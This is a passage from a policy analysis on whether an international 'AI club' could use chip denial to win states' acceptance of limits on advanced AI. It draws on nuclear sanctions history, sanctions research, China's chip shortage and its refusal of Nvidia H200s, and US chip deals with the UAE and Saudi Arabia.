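A state that waits may see restrictions eased, as India did. Jayita Sarkar, the fourth reviewer, lists American exceptions for India going back to 1966, including waivers that kept reactor fuel flowing after a 1978 law restricted it. In 2008 the nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India again, although it had kept its weapons and never signed the treaty. A government that expected an AI coalition to ease its restrictions in the same way would discount D heavily, because it would be comparing a few decades of restricted supply with a permanent gain.

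In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reviews several cases from the 1970s, including South Korea and Pakistan, and concludes that optimism about America's ability to dissuade countries is misplaced. That seems right for Pakistan but too pessimistic for South Korea, which faced a serious enemy and still gave up its planned reprocessing plant.

Iran falls between the two groups. American sanctions on their own achieved little from the 1980s onwards, but much wider international sanctions, together with inducements, led to the 2015 agreement in which Iran limited its uranium enrichment. The United States withdrew from it in 2018, and Iran then went well beyond the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and UN sanctions returned that September. Since then, the effect of sanctions on Iran's choices has been impossible to separate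 from the effect of military attack.

Writing a year after the American withdrawal, Miller (2019) recommended that governments give prompt, meaningful sanctions relief when a state accepts a bargain. He also advised them to put the nuclear issue ahead of other quarrels, and sometimes to lift unrelated sanctions as well. A state gains nothing by giving in if the penalty continues for a different reason. This is a particular problem for an AI club because the American chip controls on China have had military purposes from the start, so China could reasonably doubt that a safety agreement would end them.

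### Why adversaries concede less

Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work in general. The best-known count, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, found success in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of those 40. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he thought direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, the target never made the required concession in eight, and six were trade disputes. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) later expanded the collection to 174 cases for the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*.

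Pape's objection matters for AI because a coalition could not safely threaten to invade a nuclear-armed contender. If force produced many of the apparent successes of sanctions, a coalition that relies on economic pressure alone should expect a lower success rate.

However, both counts may understate what threats achieve. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reasons that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so before they begin, so most successes should come at the threat stage. His data on economic and regulatory disputes support this. This is encouraging for a club like Nordhaus's, whose members hope never to levy the tariff. But much less is at stake in a regulatory dispute than in a decision about a weapon that a government thinks it needs to survive.

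Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, also explains why a penalty that works on a friend can fail on an enemy. He compares two cases from the early 1990s. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, UN sanctions cost it about half of its pre-war national product, and it still refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory. The United States imposed a far smaller penalty on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees over settlements in the occupied territories. In 1992, a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements.

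Drezner argues that when a state expecting further conflict gives in, it loses what the sender demanded and makes the sender stronger or more confident in the next dispute. An ally expects fewer such disputes, so it can concentrate on the immediate harm. When sanctions would hurt the target much more than the sender, Drezner predicts significant concessions from an ally but only moderate ones from an adversary. When the harm to each side is closer, he predicts only minor concessions from an adversary and no sanctions threats between allies. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) reports statistical tests that strongly support the theory.

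The joining condition can include this second loss. Let F be the damage that giving in does to a state's position in later disputes, so that membership is worth 1 − F instead of 1. Joining then pays when

D > [q(V − 1) + F] / (1 − q).

With a prize of V = 1.5 and odds of q = 0.1, an ally with F = 0 joins if D is above about 0.06. An adversary with F = 0.1 joins only if D is above about 0.17, roughly three times as much. Even a government that thinks the prize is modest could therefore refuse. Grieco argued in terms of relative gains that a deal might strengthen a rival more than the state that accepts it. Drezner adds that yielding under pressure can invite more pressure, even if the terms are fair.

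His theory also predicts that governments will be most eager to sanction the adversaries from whom they can expect the smallest concessions. The American chip controls on China fit this prediction, though they may be worth imposing just to constrain China.

### What the United States threatened to take away

Most of the penalties in Miller's account had little to do with nuclear technology. The United States threatened to withdraw military aid, economic aid and trade, so these were external penalties in Nordhaus's sense. The AI proposals rely mainly on denied inputs. The nuclear equivalent is export controls, and in his reply to the reviewers Miller doubts that they work unless governments also enforce them with sanctions.

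Before 1980, America's European allies supplied Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil and Egypt with technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Sarkar argues that American policy in the 1970s looks far less effective once all such exports are counted. Miller replies that the United States eventually brought them under control, and that there are no clear cases of European governments sponsoring them after 1980. Both may be right, since the controls took years to become effective and Pakistan obtained what it needed in the meantime.

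Jacob (2023), a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, distinguishes sanctions that limit a nuclear programme's resources from those that change a government's reasons for having one, much as Kustra distinguishes constraint from persuasion. It finds that sanctions have sometimes contributed significantly to ending nuclear programmes, alongside other causes. Denied inputs limit resources but do little to change why a government wants the weapon. In the South Korean and Taiwanese cases, the decisive threat was to the whole relationship with the United States.

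Chip controls should be easier to enforce than nuclear ones were, because so few companies make advanced chips. But even if the controls hold, the nuclear cases suggest more strongly that they would slow a determined state than that they would bring it into a coalition, as the AI proposals intend. A coalition that wanted the South Korean result would probably have to put a state's trade or security at risk as well.

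### How far the comparison holds for AI

The states that enforced the nuclear rules already had the bomb. Coe argues that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop its spread because each would have lost influence over its own allies if those allies had acquired it. None of the cases above involved making a leading nuclear power give up the race. The nearest attempt was the Baruch Plan of 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It would have placed atomic energy under an international authority, with no Security Council veto over punishments. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. That refusal is a closer precedent for the United States and China today than South Korea's decision to give up its weapons program.

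Among allies, much of the nuclear restraint credited to sanctions came from protection. Gartzke and Kroenig cite a study by Bleek and Lorber which found that nuclear guarantees reduce a state's reason to build its own weapons. A guarantee lowers V because it gives the state much of the security it wanted from the bomb. The United States could offer its allies similar protection in AI. But it could hardly offer China credible protection against the United States, and protection would not replace the economic leadership that a contender might also want. An AI club is therefore less promising for contenders than the record of American allies suggests.

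Gartzke and Kroenig also report a finding by Brown and Kaplow that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This supports O'Keefe's worry about states that take the benefits of an AI agreement and then leave.

A bomb is still useful to a country that gets it late. Pakistan's weapons deter India even though India tested first, so a programme delayed ten years by sanctions can keep most of its value. In a race for a decisive lead in AI, the same delay could make that lead unattainable. Denial can therefore lower q much further in AI than it could for nuclear weapons. If a state suffers the penalty whether or not it succeeds, as nuclear states generally did, it gives up when D > q(V − 1). With V = 1.5, a state with a 70 per cent chance of getting the bomb gives up only if D is above 0.35, while a state with a 10 per cent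 chance of winning an AI race gives up if D is above 0.05.

This difference favours the club, provided that its members hold back too. If they keep racing, waiting is too risky for a contender, because coming second may be worth little. India could delay its second test for 24 years and still build a deterrent, but a government that believed the first superintelligence would be decisive would not expect to have that long.

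Unlike nuclear weapons, AI also earns money, so the nearest parallel is nuclear power. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Miller argues that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek the bomb, although the programmes make them more capable of building one. These countries are easier for foreign intelligence agencies to watch, and they have more to lose because sanctions could cripple their power industry. By the same reasoning, an economy that relied on foreign chips for its hospitals, banks and offices would have a higher D than North Korea ever did.

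But civilian income can also make the limits harder to accept. A country can run power reactors without making its own enriched uranium or plutonium, so a ban on sensitive nuclear work takes away little of its electricity. In AI, the same training run can produce a commercial product and a military advantage, so strict limits would take away some of the income that membership is supposed to protect. Light limits like those Trager and colleagues propose would not, and nuclear power is a better guide to how governments would respond to them.

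The last difference is how long the coalition can keep up the pressure. Once North Korea had a working bomb, sanctions could punish it but not take the bomb away. An AI developer has to keep buying chips, so denial can keep reducing an outsider's odds of winning the race long after the first shortage. This makes denying chips more effective than denying most nuclear exports, at least until the outsider has trained a system strong enough to be decisive. Denial would then lose force, because the system's weights would not wear out and running them would take far fewer chips than the whole race had.

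Because the need is continual, the outsider also always has a reason to look for another supplier. The Belfer Center brief warns that the United States is losing influence over other countries' nuclear choices as its nuclear industry declines and they buy less from it. That industry declined mostly for commercial reasons, but a chip embargo can cause the same loss of influence faster, because it gives the target's own chipmakers customers who cannot buy elsewhere.

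## China: what denial has cost it and how it has responded

China is the only contender already subject to denial. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These four years provide some evidence about q, the odds of winning from outside a coalition. They also show how Beijing reacts when Washington offers to restore access to some chips, as it did in July and December 2025.

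### The shortage of chips

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the world market. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Epoch therefore converts both totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips (first sold in 2022) that would do the same amount of arithmetic. Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent if every uncertainty in the estimate falls in Huawei's favour.

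Export controls account for much of this gap. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and Epoch expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage through 2030. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese production of this memory is growing quickly, and Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects the amount of computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Together, these forecasts give Nvidia a 99-fold advantage in 2028, so a Huawei that relied on Chinese memory would make only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only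 11 per cent.

Huawei's recent output is also higher than China could achieve alone. In 2024 it bought roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Chinese buyers stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls on it began in January 2025, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show the cooling units on and around the buildings, and the heat those units can remove indicates how much power the computers inside could use. Huawei's sales over time suggest which chips were installed. The estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2,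 the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. After a broad search of Chinese sites, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028, or about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has.

China is less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. Those totals include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, but they suggest that chips are China's main constraint, which is the aim of the export controls.

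Domestic output is a poor measure of the chips Chinese companies can use, however, because they also rent Nvidia chips abroad, buy smuggled ones and legally import weaker models. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million graphics cards that comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia's output is also divided among customers worldwide, so no American developer gets close to all of it. The gap between a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one is therefore probably much smaller than 25 to one, though still large.

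### Why Chinese models have stayed close

The best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones, even though their developers have so few chips. In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues placed China at the frontier based on GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two models whose weights anyone can download. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might be as long as nine months.

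RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had warned against reading too much into such comparisons. It expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, while the United States kept far more chips, and better ones. A developer can match a rival's model with one good training run, but a country needs many more chips to use that model across its economy or to run thousands of research experiments at once. If AI systems increasingly do the research, the capacity to run experiments could matter more to q than the capacity to use models across the economy.

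Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on an outdated view of AI as mainly a matter of hardware. Its chief example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals, helped by better memory management and synthetic training data. DeepSeek is good evidence that developers can do more with each chip, but American developers can use the same methods on many more chips. If both sides adopt a technique that doubles what each chip achieves, their relative computing power doesn't change. Better algorithms therefore help the side with fewer chips much more when its goal is a fixed level of capability, such as a model good enough for a factory or a drone, than when its goal is to reach a capability first.

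Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can keep a developer close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake the leader, because somebody has to build the stronger model first. American companies can also make distillation harder. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes tighter safeguards against it at OpenAI and Anthropic, and links these safeguards and the new limits on computing to delays at Z.AI and DeepSeek. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise treats the loss of chips and model outputs as a joint threat to methods Chinese developers have long used.

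The best indication of what rented chips are worth comes from Moonshot, the Beijing company behind Kimi, which usually leaves six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release brought the same improvement as before, a 12-month interval would halve Moonshot's rate of progress, and it would lose six months' worth of progress every year. It would lose less if it used the extra time to make each release better.

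Moonshot is probably an extreme case. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company rents its training capacity and prefers foreign providers, so it has more to lose than a company with its own data centres. The forecast also comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cut-off.

Faisal also reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, and that the new rule on foreign data centres could delay the release until 2027. But Washington issued that rule only in mid-November, so it can't be the main reason a model due that month was still in training. Earlier shortages or the loss of distillation are likelier causes, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

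### Whether the effect will fade

Every year of denial gives Chinese companies more reason to use Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's hardware.

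DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By Epoch's figures, each chip does about half the arithmetic of an H100, so the cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about the same as Horinger. Epoch expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek's order alone would take about half of that year's production.

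The switch has been slow and difficult so far. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still answered most of its users' requests on Western hardware. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand inside China has since outgrown its capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the shortage to get worse because China's need for computing is growing exponentially.

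Huawei hopes to escape the controls by stacking layers of circuits, which would increase density without ASML's machines. It already does this in phone chips. The controls don't cover most of the equipment for bonding the layers, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading supplier, rose from about 27 per cent in early 2025 to 45 per cent by the end of that year. But Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, and Epoch expects Nvidia to have stacked chips, made with a much finer process, in 2028. Epoch thinks Huawei could catch up eventually, but probably not this decade.

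So the effect of denial should last until about 2030, and nobody can say much about it after that. How this affects q depends on when a government expects the race to end. If Beijing thought the first superintelligence would arrive in 2028 and prove decisive, it would have to rate its chances as poor. If it expected advantage to build up over 20 years of widespread AI use, it could regard the present shortage as a temporary setback.

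The ordinary loss, D, looks modest as well. Shortages have made hardware expensive. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. Yet Everlyn and colleagues report that ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users. Chinese people have AI, and denial mostly affects how much they can have and how good it is.

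### Two versions of the odds

Chinese developers were cautious about their chances of taking the lead in January 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 per cent. This is one engineer's guess about companies, and the government's estimate of q may differ. Lin also made it when Chinese companies could still rent the best chips abroad. If q were 0.2, China would stay out for a prize worth twice as much as membership (V = 2) unless it stood to lose a quarter of everything it had.

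Lin was assessing a race in which the Americans keep developing AI, but they would stop in a club with strict limits. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. With 81,000 H100-equivalents working at 40 per cent of that speed, Horinger could pass the draft superintelligence treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours.

China would therefore have much better odds outside such a club than it has today. To protect a strict club, members would have to take away most of China's existing chips, or find and stop its large training runs. Under light limits, the Americans would keep racing, and the present shortage would be a reasonable basis for estimating q.

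### From the 2022 controls to the H200

According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the Biden administration required licences for certain advanced chips in 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, and Washington tightened the rules a year later to cover them. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less computing power than an H100 but fast memory, so it is more useful for running models than for training them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then reversed that decision in July.

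Beijing resisted the H20's return. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including the possibility that someone could track it or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door. Over the following weeks, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

The next offer was much better. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 matches the H100's speed and has more memory, which makes it suitable for training. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications case by case. It went on to approve about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, according to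 Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. (The Financial Times puts the allowance at up to 100,000.)

Few of the chips arrived, because Chinese customs blocked them and Beijing insisted on approving every purchase separately. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing then relaxed slightly, and by mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of the rest off the mainland and directed the companies to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many chips.

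By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October but had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

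The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule restricting American exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Iran and Russia. Until then, a Chinese developer could train on the best Nvidia chips by renting them in a third country. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, an agency report carried by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), the Treasury and the State Department pushed for the rule, while the Commerce Department, which has to enforce it, had resisted. Enforcement has been a weakness before. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company hadn't known.

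The quantities that Beijing turned away were large by Chinese standards. The table counts each H200 as one H100-equivalent.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster of Huawei chips | about 80,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, operating in November 2026 | 81,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Ten companies' full allowance at 75,000 each | 750,000 |
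| Huawei's whole output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |
| Nvidia's whole output in 2026 | 23 million |

The chips in Hong Kong alone could have filled seven sites like Horinger. The Council on Foreign Relations had opposed the sales because, it argued, 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. If the Chinese government were in a hurry to win the AI race, it would presumably have taken the chips.

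### Why Beijing turned chips away

Beijing hasn't publicly explained its import restrictions, but the best-supported explanation is that it wants to stop depending on American technology. AsiaOne has reported this as the reason, and the pattern of approvals fits it. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 altogether, but should use Chinese processors to run their models. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so Beijing seems to have let in foreign chips where it had no good substitute and kept the rest of the market for its own industry.

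Huang has made a commercial argument from the same premise, warning that American restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). James thinks this has largely happened, and that the H200 came too late for Nvidia to win back its customers (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

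Huawei already sells everything it can make, which complicates this explanation. Keeping out H200s wins it no extra sales this year and leaves Chinese developers short of chips. The benefit would have to come later. Developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to rewrite their software for Huawei's, and are then less likely to switch back. Chipmakers can also invest in new factories with more confidence if they know cheap imports won't return. These are reasonable aims for a government that expects a long contest, but in a short one the benefits may come too late to make up for the chip shortage.

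Fear of another cut-off would lead to the same policy. Washington allowed the H20, stopped it and allowed it again within two years, and Chatham House calls recent American policy inconsistent and mercurial. The end of licensed shipments in November 2026 would have confirmed any suspicion that supply was unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 10 per cent chance of winning with its own chips. Buying foreign chips raises this to 15 per cent if the supply lasts, but lowers it to 5 per cent if the seller later stops, because the country's own chipmakers will have fallen behind. Buying is then worthwhile only if the country thinks the supply is more likely than not to last. The same reasoning applies to an AI club, which would ask China to rely on a promise of chips for many years.

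The evidence that China fears tampering comes mostly from its regulator's questions about the H20. The fear has some basis in American legislation. The Chip Security Act, a bill moving through Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. This is a problem for an AI club, because Belfield and others would rely on similar features to check that members keep their promises. But fear of tampering doesn't explain China's treatment of the H200 very well. If officials thought the chips were dangerous, they probably wouldn't have let ByteDance and Tencent use 20,000 of them to train the country's most important models.

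Beijing may also have been bargaining. If it had accepted the H200 eagerly, it would have shown Washington how much it valued the chips, and Washington might have demanded more in return. By holding back, it could present the licences as a small favour and wait for better chips, or for the chipmaking equipment that it needs more. American officials have treated chips as something to trade. SemiAnalysis records that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the return of Nvidia sales as necessary to restart Chinese supplies of key materials. The stock in Hong Kong is also consistent with bargaining, since Beijing could release it within days as part of a deal. Against this, the American trade representative said that chip controls didn't come up when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, although the meeting was an obvious opportunity for China to ask for a better offer.

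The desire for self-sufficiency and the fear of being cut off are nearly the same motive, and together they explain the most about Beijing's response. Bargaining could have affected the timing. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, since some were paying triple prices for them through middlemen, but the government overruled them. An AI club should therefore be wary of relying on the technology industry to persuade Beijing to join.

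### What China has not been offered

The H20 and H200 came with a price and some security conditions, but no limits on what China could develop. The licences didn't require it to cap training runs, admit inspectors or adopt safety rules. Beijing refused the chips without having been offered a place in a coalition, so its conduct doesn't directly test the exchange that O'Keefe or Belfield proposes.

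It does suggest that chips alone are a weaker inducement than those proposals assume. If Beijing turned away most of the chips when they came without limits, it would find them less attractive with limits. But a club would offer China two things that the licences did not. Its limits would also bind the United States, which might be worth more to China than the H200s. And a treaty could make the chip supply harder to cut off than a licence, which the next president can withdraw. Nobody knows how Beijing would value either, because neither has been offered.

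It is also hard to infer V from Beijing's refusals. Beijing may not believe in a decisive prize, and so see no need to hurry. It could equally believe in one, expect it after 2030, and think that its own chip industry is the only safe way to reach it. In the first case it might join a club for modest benefits, but in the second it would treat membership as a trap.

### What China has agreed to on safety

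China has taken cautious positions on AI safety in 2026 that commit it to little. When people in the AI industry proposed slowing development down, Beijing called the idea fearmongering. A state would react this way if it didn't believe in the danger, but also if it did and expected its rivals to use a pause to preserve their lead. At the May summit the two governments discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing.

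They got further in September, when Xi visited Washington. The two sides agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of what both leaders now call "super intelligence", with the next round due by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese account, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), confirms the channel and the November talks but gives few details. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Each government can therefore decide what it has to report.

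Washington was at least as wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the talks but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Most proposals for an AI club assume American leadership and treat recruiting China as the difficulty. But in 2026 neither country was offering to accept limits, and the United States was objecting to international rules more loudly than China, which is building its own organisation for AI cooperation.

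In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement builds on a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment requires inspection or slows anyone's research. A government intent on winning the AI race could still sign both, because it too would want to avoid a machine starting a war by mistake.

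These agreements still have some value. One government could learn through a working incident channel that the other had lost control of a system. Regular talks could show each government how seriously the other takes the risk, which is crucial in the models of shared danger. But China gave up almost nothing by accepting the agreements, so its acceptance is little evidence of how it would respond to strict limits.

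Both governments have also kept these talks apart from the dispute over chips. Washington issued its rule on rented chips the same week Trump was due to travel to China, and American officials expected Beijing to delay any retaliation until after the visit. The leaders still made their statement on military AI. An AI club would have to make China's access to chips depend on its conduct on safety, which neither government has publicly proposed.

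## States that are not competing to lead

Most governments have almost no chance of building the most advanced AI first. They would lose little by accepting limits on frontier development, while losing access to chips would hold back the hospitals, banks and armies that are starting to depend on AI. The climate club's assumption that states lose much less by joining than by staying out should therefore hold for them. Since 2023 the United States has used chips to try to win over several such states, with some success, but it has asked them for loyalty and security controls rather than limits on AI.

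### What near-zero odds do to the decision

Under the joining condition, a state with no chance of winning (q = 0) has reason to join if denial would cause it any loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of winning hardly changes this. With those odds, a government that valued winning at ten times membership would still join if it stood to lose more than 0.9 per cent of what it has through denial.

Most states are in roughly this position. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* reports that the United States attracted $159 billion of private AI investment in 2025, and that American institutions produced 40 notable models to Europe's three. Across Latin America, Africa and most of Asia, governments mainly provide land and electricity for data centres, while foreign companies keep the chips and the models.

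Some of these states would still lose something under strict limits. France has contracted with Mistral, a French developer, for military AI that runs on French servers, and South Korea has its own large language model, HyperCLOVA X. Both governments want independence more than leadership, so licences and safety tests would hardly trouble them. But the draft superintelligence treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop Mistral from training new models of the size it already sells.

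### G42 and Humain

The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 gave up Chinese partners to get American chips. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so its decisions are close to state decisions. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In 2023 the US government began to require licences for advanced chips sent to the Gulf, partly because it feared the chips would end up in China.

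That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The two companies also signed an agreement on security and responsible use, which they had worked out with both governments.

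Chips reached the UAE slowly under the Biden administration. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that the administration took months to help broker the Microsoft deal and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE. Microsoft later said that its licences from that period had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the country, or about 7,000 H100s.

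The offer grew much larger under President Trump. In May 2025 the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. In November 2025, almost two years after Xiao's announcement, the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 itself, subject to security and reporting requirements.

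Saudi Arabia reached the same terms as G42 faster. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, in May 2025. The next day, Nvidia announced that it would supply an initial 18,000 GB300 chips. In November, Humain received authorisation for the same number of chips as G42, on the same conditions.

G42's choice is good evidence that denying chips to a state that can't make its own can change its behaviour. The company gave up working partnerships for chips that took two years to arrive in quantity, presumably because Chinese suppliers had nothing comparable to offer. But the UAE also relies on the United States for its defence, so chips were probably not its only reason to move closer to Washington.

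### The three-tier rule

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have applied this kind of bargain to the whole world. It divided countries into three groups. A small number of close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy them at all. Everyone else could buy moderate quantities but would need permission for large ones.

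As the Carnegie Endowment explains, a company in the middle group could import up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Each country in that group had a cap of 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, which it could double by signing an agreement with the United States. Data-centre operators that met strict security and reporting standards could exceed the caps, but they still could not build the very largest sites in much of the world. Trusted American cloud companies could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

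The rule came closer to an AI club than anything Washington has tried since. It set common standards, gave more chips to countries that accepted them, and treated similar countries alike. By restricting chip supply, it also kept the middle group from building the largest training sites, but it placed no such limit on Washington.

India, Singapore and the UAE objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the caps were high enough for much of the commercial use in most countries, though India would probably have reached its cap quickly. So part of the complaint was about rank. A government with no hope of leading may still dislike signing a document that requires it to stay behind, and the joining condition does not account for that.

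The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It then negotiated with individual countries. The table shows how much this changed for the UAE, counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100s and assuming that the 500,000 chips a year would be GB300s.

| Arrangement | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE under Biden-era licences | about 7,000 |
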